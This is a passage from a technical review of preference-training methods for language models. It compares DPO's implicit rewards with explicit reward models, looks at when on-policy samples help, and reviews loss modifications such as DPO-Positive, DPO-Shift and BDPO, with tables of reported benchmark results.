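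An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, confirmed this. It is easy to check a proposed route but generally hard to find one. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the DPO loss distinguished correct from incorrect routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit reward model's 98.0%, but generated no correct routes.

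The Hamiltonian result undercuts part of Swamy and colleagues' argument. They attribute the higher accuracy of explicit rewards on held-out pairs to the difficulty of generation, but the result shows that an implicit reward can be accurate even if the model has not learned to generate correct responses. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still help explain why DPO policies write worse responses.

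Their own explanation is that implicit rewards rely too heavily on the exact words in a response. Suppose every response is a single token and training changes only the network's last layer. The last layer of a language model has a separate vector for each token, and a DPO step changes only the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. Any two tokens absent from the training pairs keep their original logits, so their implicit rewards stay equal. The last layer of an explicit reward model has a single vector that scores the hidden representation of the whole response. Training on one good answer therefore raises the scores of new answers with similar representations, which usually have similar meanings.

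The earlier explanation of how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes" made the opposite simplification. It kept the token vectors fixed and let the hidden vector change. Real training changes both, so neither account is complete.

An experiment with longer responses and full training supports the explanation based on exact words. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit reward and an implicit reward to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement, then tested both on paraphrases. Both ranked the original statements perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so training had made the implicit reward prefer paraphrases of disagreement to paraphrases of agreement.

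Results on ordinary datasets were less extreme. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
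| Math | Math from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward was more accurate on responses with new wording, but the implicit reward was ten points more accurate when the subject changed from chat to math and code. Razin and colleagues do not know why. Lin and colleagues found that, for Gemma-2B, the more accurate reward on reasoning questions depended on the training data. After training on Chatbot Arena comparisons, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit reward 62.0%. After training on UltraFeedback, the general chat dataset that Razin and colleagues used, the scores were 71.7% and 83.0%. An explicit reward is therefore not always more accurate on unfamiliar responses. Its clearest advantage is on newly worded responses to familiar tasks, which are roughly what a policy produces during online training.

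### Moving the reward model into offline training

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the reward model's contribution from that of fresh samples. In their controlled comparison of offline and iterated DPO on Anthropic's dialogues, the explicit reward model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than the implicit reward did, and it was better at identifying the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

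This suggested using the reward model without generating any responses. Their method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), first fits an explicit reward model to the offline pairs. It then replaces each all-or-nothing label with a probability. If the reward model gives the chosen response a probability $\hat p$ of winning, the target is

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p$$

and the loss on the pair is

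$$-t\log p_\theta - (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the win probability implied by the policy. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, the target is 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the chosen response's implicit reward is 1.73 above the rejected one's. DPO would keep widening this gap without limit. With $\alpha = 0$, a reward model that strongly disagrees with a label can even reverse it.

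The table gives results for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The win rate is the average of two rates, one against the starting model's responses and one against the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Training | Source of labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Original labels | 63.3% |
| DP3O | Original labels and explicit reward probabilities | 68.0% |
| Iterated DPO | Implicit reward | 66.8% |
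| Iterated DPO | Explicit reward | 72.7% |
| Iterated DP3O | Explicit reward probabilities | 74.3% |

Iterated DPO beat offline DPO by 3.5 points when it used the implicit reward for labeling. Switching to the explicit reward added another 5.9 points. This is the strongest evidence here that the separate reward model matters, because the iterated runs differed only in the source of their labels.

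Fresh samples still helped, raising DP3O's win rate by 6.3 points. Without them, DP3O achieved about half of the gain from iterated DPO with explicit labels. Offline DP3O was 4.7 points behind iterated DPO in this test, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The difference was larger against the dataset's chosen responses, which DP3O beat 53.2% of the time and iterated DPO beat 61.1% of the time. However, DP3O took 42% less time to train.

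Two methods that soften every label by the same amount scored 54.7% and 58.3%, below ordinary DPO. Softer labels are therefore not enough by themselves, and the reward model's separate estimate for each pair was useful. DP3O also performed worse with an implicit reward as its teacher than with an explicit one.

The improvement was smaller on larger models. DP3O raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. It scored the same as DPO on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark.

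### Does the reward model simply have less room to memorize?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the explicit model's advantage to its smaller range of possible functions. They prove that when the true preferences are among $|\mathcal{F}|$ candidate functions, the expected squared error of the fitted preferences, by a standard distance between probabilities, is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

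with probability $1-\delta$ after $n$ labels. A smaller set of candidates therefore gives a better guarantee. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the last layer of the reward model has about 2,000 weights, while that of the policy has about 103 million.

To test whether this matters in practice, they trained both types of reward on randomly assigned labels. After three epochs, the implicit reward had memorized the labels almost perfectly, and its loss on correctly labeled test pairs had risen. The explicit reward had learned almost nothing from them, so its test loss stayed near the level of guessing.

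This result challenges the assumption that the two can express the same functions, which Swamy and colleagues thought held reasonably well in their Pythia experiments. But it is weaker evidence about capacity than it looks, because the layers below the last one also have more than a billion weights, and networks of that size can usually memorize random labels if they train for long enough. A safer conclusion is that models memorize faster with the DPO loss under the same training settings. That would still matter, because developers normally stop after one or a few epochs.

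### How labels and fresh samples depend on each other

Tang and colleagues argued instead that on-policy sampling is the pivotal difference, and their shuffling experiment suggests that labels from a separate judge are not always enough to close the gap. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, one outside model labeled both the online and offline responses, so a better reward model cannot explain the online advantage there.

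The experiments that vary the labeler are consistent with both fresh samples and the quality of the labeler contributing to the gap. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterated DPO on Gemma-2B and measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Offline DPO scored 10.1%, iterated DPO with implicit labels 11.1%, and iterated DPO with explicit labels 13.9%. As in the Pythia experiments, fresh samples helped somewhat with the weaker labeler and considerably more with the better one. The iterated runs also used additional prompts, so the one-point gain with implicit labels may not come entirely from fresher responses.

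Fresh samples do harm when enough of the preference labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the original labels before training. Offline DPO's average win rate fell to 37.6%, but iterated DPO's fell to 11.3%, and its responses beat the starting model's only 16.8% of the time. Iterated DPO's reward model had learned from the corrupted labels, and each round trained the policy further on that model's mistakes. With 30% of labels flipped, iterated DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%.

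*Ultra-DPO* provides evidence that fresh samples can help without an explicit reward model. In its tests on Anthropic's dialogues, DPO achieved higher win rates than GRPO with a learned reward model while both policies were close to the reference. As DPO moved further from the reference, its win rate peaked and then fell, even though its accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept improving. GRPO's win rate did not fall within the range tested. Poor ranking of responses like those in the preference dataset therefore cannot explain DPO's decline.

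The proposed method keeps the DPO loss on the human-labeled pairs and also trains on the policy's own samples, using the implicit reward to score them. The added term pushes each sample's log probability up or down in proportion to $\beta_1 - \beta_2$ times the log ratio of its current probability to its reference probability. Here $\beta_1$ scales the implicit reward and $\beta_2$ sets the KL penalty on these samples. If $\beta_1$ is larger, the term further raises the probability of responses that training has already made more likely. If $\beta_2$ is larger, it acts as a reverse KL penalty, like the one in HyPO. The method outperformed DPO, PPO, GRPO and online preference learning across several benchmarks, without a separate reward model or new preference labels.

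## Experiments on which response pairs to collect

Pairs from a public dataset take almost no effort to obtain. On-policy pairs, which are sampled from the model in training, take more because the model has to write both responses and a person or another model has to compare them. In experiments, on-policy pairs have greatly improved some models and made others worse.

### Fresh samples and the negative gradient

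Unlike imitating good responses, online DPO trains on samples from the current policy and pushes down the probability of the worse response in each pair. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the second feature a "negative gradient". They tried to separate the effects of the two features by comparing methods with one, both or neither.

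| Method | Samples from the current policy | Pushes responses down |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE, online DPO | Yes | Yes |
| Reward-weighted regression or best-of-N on fresh samples | Yes | No |
| Offline DPO and IPO | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | No | No |

REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, raises the probability of samples that score above average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Reward-weighted regression imitates every sample, with more weight on those that score well, while best-of-N training imitates only the highest-scoring of N samples.

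The first experiments used an artificial task with ten-token responses, a vocabulary of 100 tokens and an exact reward function. The reward peaked on tokens that the reference policy rarely produced in one version of the task and often produced in the other. Tajwar and colleagues fixed the total number of samples for best-of-N training and varied how many they drew at a time. Drawing fewer at a time keeps the samples close to the current policy, whereas a large batch goes stale because the policy changes before training has used all of it. Small batches worked better in both versions, but stale samples did much less harm when the reference policy already produced the best tokens often.

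They then trained language models to write responses of a particular length. A reward model learned the goal from preference pairs, so fresh samples added no new human judgement. When the goal was the shortest possible response, PPO with batches of 64 produced shorter responses than PPO with batches of up to 256. When the goal was the dataset's average length of 203, which the reference policy already tended to produce, batch size made no significant difference. In a third version, the goal was again the shortest possible response, but 95% of the responses in the preference data were cut to short lengths that the reference policy seldom produced. Fresh samples had a larger advantage in this version than in the first. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression showed the same pattern.

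The full-scale test used a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and general instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. Fresher samples again raised true rewards for REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling matters most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference policy. They expect this situation to be common, because raters tend to favor longer responses than models write by default.

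Training does not need new samples for every update. On the brevity task, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's safeguard against samples that have become too unlike the current policy. Best-of-N training, which has no such safeguard, improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many.

Comparisons among offline methods tested the effect of the negative gradient alone. When the goal was brevity, DPO produced much shorter responses than fine-tuning on the chosen responses, but the two methods performed about equally when the goal was average length. DPO also improved true reward more than fine-tuning did on AlpacaFarm and, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on UltraFeedback. In the artificial task, adding a penalty on rejected responses to best-of-N training closed most of its gap with IPO.

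Online DPO, which combines the two features, learned faster and reached a better result on both brevity tasks than offline DPO, PPO or imitation of fresh samples. All the methods performed similarly on the average-length task. The benefit of making some responses less likely therefore also depends on how far the policy has to move.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering training

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by the order in which methods shift probability between responses. Imitating a fixed set of good responses reduces the forward KL from the optimal policy, averaged over that policy's responses. This is "mode-covering" because it pushes up the probability of every good response. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples reduces the reverse KL from the optimal policy, which is "mode-seeking" because it first raises the probability of good responses that the policy being trained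 already produces.

Suppose each response has its own logit, the current policy is $p$ and the optimal policy is $q$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The reverse update contains a factor of $p(y)$, so the probability of a response that the policy rarely generates changes slowly. The table shows three steps with $\eta = 1$. Responses A and B are equally good, but the policy initially generates A ten times as often as B.

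| Policy | A | B | C (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.780 |
| After three forward steps | 0.524 | 0.131 | 0.345 |
| After three reverse steps | 0.694 | 0.034 | 0.272 |
| Optimal policy | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |

After three steps, the mode-seeking policy gives a good answer 73% of the time and the mode-covering policy 65%. The mode-seeking policy almost always gives the same good answer, even though the optimal policy would give both good answers equally often. The difference between the two policies matters because developers stop training early. With enough steps, both policies would reach the optimum.

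The same factor limits how much fresh samples can help. Suppose B is the only good answer, and A, B and C have current probabilities of 0.300, 0.001 and 0.699 and optimal probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The reverse update could then be about a hundred times smaller than the forward one. The brevity tasks avoid this problem because the reward rises gradually as responses get shorter, so a policy that cannot yet write a very short response can still find slightly shorter ones and build on them.

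Offline DPO does not minimize the reverse KL, but Tajwar and colleagues argue that its negative gradient has a similar mode-seeking effect. Their proof that lowering the rejected response's probability also helps raise the chosen one's assumes that the two responses' gradients do not overlap on average, which rules out the overlap that causes likelihood displacement.

### Which models gained from their own samples

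In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that weaker models can do better when trained on response pairs they didn't generate. They trained five models for two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback responses or the model's own samples in each round. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, including GPT-4. *DCRM* (2025) classifies preference datasets by the source of the responses and the method of labeling. Under that scheme, UltraFeedback's pairs are "different source" and a model's own pairs are "same source". The judge model PairRM labeled all the pairs, replacing UltraFeedback's original labels.

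The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. "Off" means UltraFeedback pairs and "on" means the model's own.

| Model | Start | Off | On | Off, off | Off, on | On, off | On, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
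| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own samples as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own samples. But after a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own samples and only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback pairs. Zephyr reached 33.3% with UltraFeedback first and its own samples second, but 22.2% in the reverse order. The three weakest models did better with UltraFeedback every time, although many of these differences are only a point or two and could be partly due to chance.

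This seems to contradict what Tajwar and colleagues found, since the weakest models should produce good responses least often, but the two studies compared fresh samples with different alternatives. Tajwar and colleagues mainly used older samples from the same training run, or a fixed dataset similar to the reference policy's own responses. Sun and colleagues' alternative included responses from much stronger models, which can give a weak model examples of good answers that it would almost never generate itself.

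### A two-stage account and a test for it

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model knows little about what the judge prefers and benefits from varied responses. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the model can already write fairly good responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs.

To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were off-policy for Zephyr and were higher in quality but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own samples (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback (12.7). After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples and 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs.

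Much of the second-stage gain therefore did not require on-policy pairs. Before the length correction, Zephyr's win rate was 37.0% with Llama-3's pairs and 36.9% with its own. The experiment is evidence that quality matters in the second stage, but it cannot establish that quality and variety explain the results, because the datasets also differed in other ways.

Their test for telling the stages apart is simple. For each prompt, take two responses from the current model and two from the off-policy dataset, and have the judge compare each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's. If the model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, use on-policy pairs. Otherwise, use the dataset. (The paper's description of the reported score inverts this fraction, but the algorithm and results follow the rule given here.)

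Llama-3's responses won 62% of comparisons before training, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and the test correctly predicted that the better kind of pair for Zephyr would switch. Across the five models, with three starting points each, the test picked the better kind of pair in 14 of 15 cases.

The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback then raised its win rate by 8.5 points, while training on on-policy pairs raised it by only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the low quality of the on-policy responses, which won only 46% of comparisons after a correction for length. The test would have been correct with the same length correction, so the judge's preference for long responses may have caused the error.

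The test's result depends on the judge and the alternative dataset as well as the model. The same model could be in the first stage relative to responses from GPT-4 and in the second relative to an older dataset. The test is therefore best treated as a quick comparison of two available sources of pairs, not as a measure of how far alignment has progressed in general.

### How to sample from the current policy

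A developer who collects on-policy pairs still has to choose how to draw the two responses. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyzed this choice for policies with a separate logit for each response and rewards between 0 and 1. They measured how quickly the gaps between implicit rewards approach the gaps between true rewards.

A DPO step corrects errors in predicted win rates. The same error in reward changes the win rate less when the gap between the two responses' rewards is large, because the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.197 at a gap of 1. Training that samples all pairs equally often therefore corrects reward errors more slowly for pairs with large gaps. Sampling pairs with a gap of 1 about 27% more often than pairs with equal rewards balances the corrections. With the right step size, the error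 after each step is then roughly proportional to the square of the error before it.

Shi and colleagues prove that uniform sampling leaves an error of at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps. Their balanced sampler, which uses the implicit reward because the true one is unknown, leaves at most $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$. After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. A matching lower bound shows that uniform sampling cannot achieve the faster rate. These results assume exact gradients and sampling over every possible response, so they are a poor guide to how many steps a language model needs. With noisy gradients, the balanced sampler is guaranteed only to reduce the error to a level proportional to the noise.

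For language models, they draw some pairs entirely from the current policy. For the rest, they draw one response from a distribution that exaggerates the policy's changes from the reference and the other from a distribution that partly reverses them:

$$y_1 \sim \pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad y_2 \sim \pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-1/2}$$

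with both distributions rescaled to sum to one. In practice they approximate this by mixing the two models' logits at each token. The table gives win rates against the reference policy's responses after three rounds.

| Source of the two responses | SafeRLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
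| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The same outside reward model labeled the pairs in every run. Updating the source of the responses raised win rates by 4.5 to 5 points, well beyond the variation between random seeds. The mixed sampler added another 2.4 points on SafeRLHF but only 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where its results had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three seeds. The reward model also computed the win rates, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would prefer these responses.

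A more common approach is to sample several responses and use the best one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyzes this with a simple model in which each response is a number, the policy samples responses from a normal distribution, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. The curvature of the DPO loss, which affects how quickly training can find the optimum, is proportional to the average squared difference between the two responses in a pair.

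Measured in units of the policy's standard deviation, this average is 2 for two ordinary samples. If one response is instead the best of a very large number, the average is $d^2 + 1$, where $d$ is the distance from the policy's mean to the target. That is 10 for a policy three standard deviations from the target, five times the average for ordinary samples, and 1 for a policy already centered on the target, half the ordinary average. Taking the best of many samples therefore helps most early on, when the policy is far from the target, although a small number of samples would rarely include one three standard deviations away.

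In the paper's language-model experiment, one version of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model was trained on UltraFeedback. A second version was trained on the same data with the chosen responses replaced by the best of the model's own samples, and it beat the first 52.7% of the time. A further round with new samples produced a third version that beat the second 52.1% of the time and the first 58.6% of the time. That round also added more training, so better samples may not explain all of the gain.

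### Better chosen responses or more contrast

Taking the best of several samples improves the chosen response and usually widens its lead over the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tries to separate these effects. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

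If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, this equals $\pi_w$, so DPO only learns to imitate the chosen responses. The paper concludes from such cases that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

The formula does not impose that limit for smaller $\beta$. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the good one makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. If the reference policy also produces the good response 40% of the time, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ produces it more than 99.9% of the time. A small but consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses can therefore make a policy much better than the average chosen response, provided the data contain the good response.

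In practice, the quality of the chosen response mattered more than that of the rejected one. The experiments used the same Tulu 3 model, which had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.7% before preference training. A reward model sorted the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality. When the chosen response was the best one, the win rate after training was between 33.6% and 36.5%, whatever the level of the rejected response. When the rejected response was the worst one, moving the chosen response from the second-lowest level to the highest increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

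Another test in the paper raised the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' reward scores almost constant. The win rate rose by 8.7 points for pairs with a large gap and 7.1 points for pairs with a small one. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that models can learn surprisingly well from the difference between two weak responses, although some differences produced no gain and the benefits levelled off as the chosen responses improved. Such contrast can be enough to improve a model when no strong responses are available, but a strong chosen response is usually more useful than a worse rejected one.

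When the chosen responses are good, DPO can be nearly equivalent to imitating them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* kept the best chosen responses fixed and sampled the rejected ones from the current policy. On UltraFeedback, DPO trained this way scored 37.6%, against 35.8% for fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. On the smaller Open Assistant dataset, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%.

Pushing down random samples from a policy has no effect on average. Raising one response's probability must lower others', so the gradients of the log probabilities average to zero over the policy's own responses. When $\beta$ is small, DPO gives nearly equal weight to every pair, so the push against randomly sampled rejected responses almost cancels out. The negative gradient is useful when it carries information about which samples are worse, as in the online DPO runs of Tajwar and colleagues, where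 a reward model selected the worse of the policy's samples as the rejected ones.

A small share of on-policy responses can still help. Replacing 10% of the off-policy data with pairs whose rejected responses were on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. With good chosen responses, scores on a test of truthfulness fell by about two points. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also reports a benefit from combining responses from the model and an existing dataset, drawn with equal probability.

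### Similar samples and missing responses

A model's own samples are often too similar to teach it much. If the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the formula above returns the reference policy. Similar pairs can also cause likelihood displacement, as the refusal experiment showed. If a model solves a problem either 1% or 99% of the time, two attempts will include one correct and one incorrect answer only about 2% of the time. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one of each rises to about 15%, but the model has to write eight times as many answers and the judge has to check them all.

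*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) selects the most useful pair from a pool of candidates. The method scores each pair by multiplying the difference in quality between the two responses by a weight that is larger when the model ranks them incorrectly. A pair with a quality gap of 2 scores $2\,\sigma(-2) \approx 0.24$ if the implicit reward already favors the better response by 2. A pair with a quality gap of 1 scores $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ if the implicit reward favors the worse response by 1, so the method would choose the second pair.

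Selection cannot help if the pool contains no good response. If a model writes an answer once in a million attempts, 100,000 on-policy pairs have only an 18% chance of containing it, and the DPO loss does not directly train the model to raise the probability of a response that appears in no pair. Repeated rounds of collection and training can make such an answer more likely, and Kim and colleagues prove that coverage improves as the policy does. A stronger model can supply the answer in a single pair.

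### Errors in the judge over several rounds

On-policy pairs also depend on a judge, whose mistakes can accumulate over the rounds, as they did in the experiment with flipped labels. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied an extreme case in which a DPO model labels its own samples with its implicit reward. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became a new pair.

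The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the model's own responses. An explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 outside preferences agreed on 65.6%. Explicit rewards usually do better than implicit ones on new responses, so this result is an exception. Still, about three in ten of the implicit reward's labels disagreed with GPT-4o.

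Some of the errors consistently favored longer responses. In the first round, the responses chosen by implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Random errors can partly cancel across many pairs, but a consistent preference for length teaches the policy to write longer responses, which then become the next round's data. Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the implicit reward, after which the chosen responses were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones. For Zephyr, one round with only self-labeled pairs gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 13.3% without the penalty and 18.9% with it. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

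They also mixed the new pairs with the original preference data to limit the influence of the model's own labels. The table shows the results of two rounds.

| Training | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama-3-8B, round 1 | Llama-3-8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More offline DPO on the original pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Model prompted to judge its own responses | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
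| Implicit reward, length penalty and original pairs | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

After an earlier round of DPO, Zephyr started with a win rate of 12.7% and Llama-3-8B with 18.2%. When the models were prompted to judge their own responses, Zephyr's win rate fell in the second round, while Llama-3-8B's kept rising. Repeated training on the original pairs lowered Zephyr's win rate far more, so fresh samples with imperfect labels were still the better choice.

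An equal mixture of old and new pairs worked best for Zephyr over two rounds. After the first round, the mixture scored 19.0%, against 18.9% for new pairs alone. Chen and colleagues found no further improvement beyond three rounds.

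## Trials of repairs that keep the dataset fixed

A developer who cannot collect new pairs can still change how the model trains on the old ones. A complete repair would stop probability from moving to responses that nobody has judged and close the performance gap with online training. Most trials compare the repaired method with ordinary DPO but include no online run, so they don't test whether the repair closes that gap.

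### Anchoring the chosen response

The simplest repair trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses while DPO runs. It adds their negative log-likelihood to the loss, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Take the earlier pair with gradients $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, for which a DPO step makes both responses less likely. The step moves the weights in the direction $c\,(g_w - g_l)$, where $c$ starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the policy separates the pair. The likelihood term adds $\alpha g_w$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log probabilities change at the start of training by these amounts per unit of learning rate:

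| Weight $\alpha$ | Chosen response | Rejected response | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| 0.07 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| 1 | +0.95 | +1.85 | −0.90 |

A small weight $\alpha$ on the likelihood term corrects the fall. At $\alpha = 1$, a common setting, this term dominates, and the rejected response's likelihood rises more than the chosen one's because their gradients overlap. The right weight also changes during training. Once $c$ has shrunk to 0.01, even $\alpha = 0.07$ raises the rejected response's likelihood faster than the chosen one's.

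Cho and colleagues criticize the method for this sensitivity. In their 100-epoch run with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the likelihood term made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but the policy moved far from the reference.

The term also determines what happens to unseen responses, and the result is not always desirable. In the example with unlimited comparisons of A and B only, moving probability from C to A and B while keeping their ratio fixed always lowers the loss, so C ends with no probability. This is the right result if C has a reward of −5, but if C has a reward of 2, the average reward is at most 0.82, below the reference policy's 0.90.

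Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a more selective anchor, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). As Cho and colleagues write it, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda\max(0,\,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))\big)$$

The DPO-Positive penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference policy, and it then multiplies the upward push on that response by $1+\lambda$. It does not control which responses gain the probability that the rejected response loses. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 has zero loss, even though C has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. In a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each, Cho and colleagues found that both DPO and DPO-Positive raised the probability of some unseen responses.

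### Changing the credit for lowering the rejected response

Cho and colleagues proposed Bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The mixture's probability for the rejected response cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, so lowering that response's probability can improve the loss only up to a limit. Any further improvement has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response.

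Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

An equal fall in both log probabilities, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged, raises this one.

The earlier pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 shows how strongly each loss discourages displacement. With $\beta = 1$:

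| Loss | At the start | Both fall (0.2, 0.01) | Chosen rises (0.8, 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| DPO + likelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.609 | 1.792 | 0.405 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.693 | 0.336 | 0.182 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 0.693 | 0.225 | 0.198 |
| BDPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.742 | 0.300 |

All four repairs give a lower loss when the chosen response becomes more likely than when both responses become less likely. Only BDPO and the likelihood term give a higher loss when both become less likely than when the model is left untrained. For a dataset with a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that if the BDPO loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. This guarantee does not extend to many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

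A policy that always produces the chosen response minimizes the BDPO loss for a single pair, whatever $\beta$ is. The loss therefore no longer leads to the RLHF optimum, even in theory. Like the likelihood term, BDPO and DPO-Shift also take probability from C, however good it is, because raising the probabilities of A and B in proportion lowers the loss.

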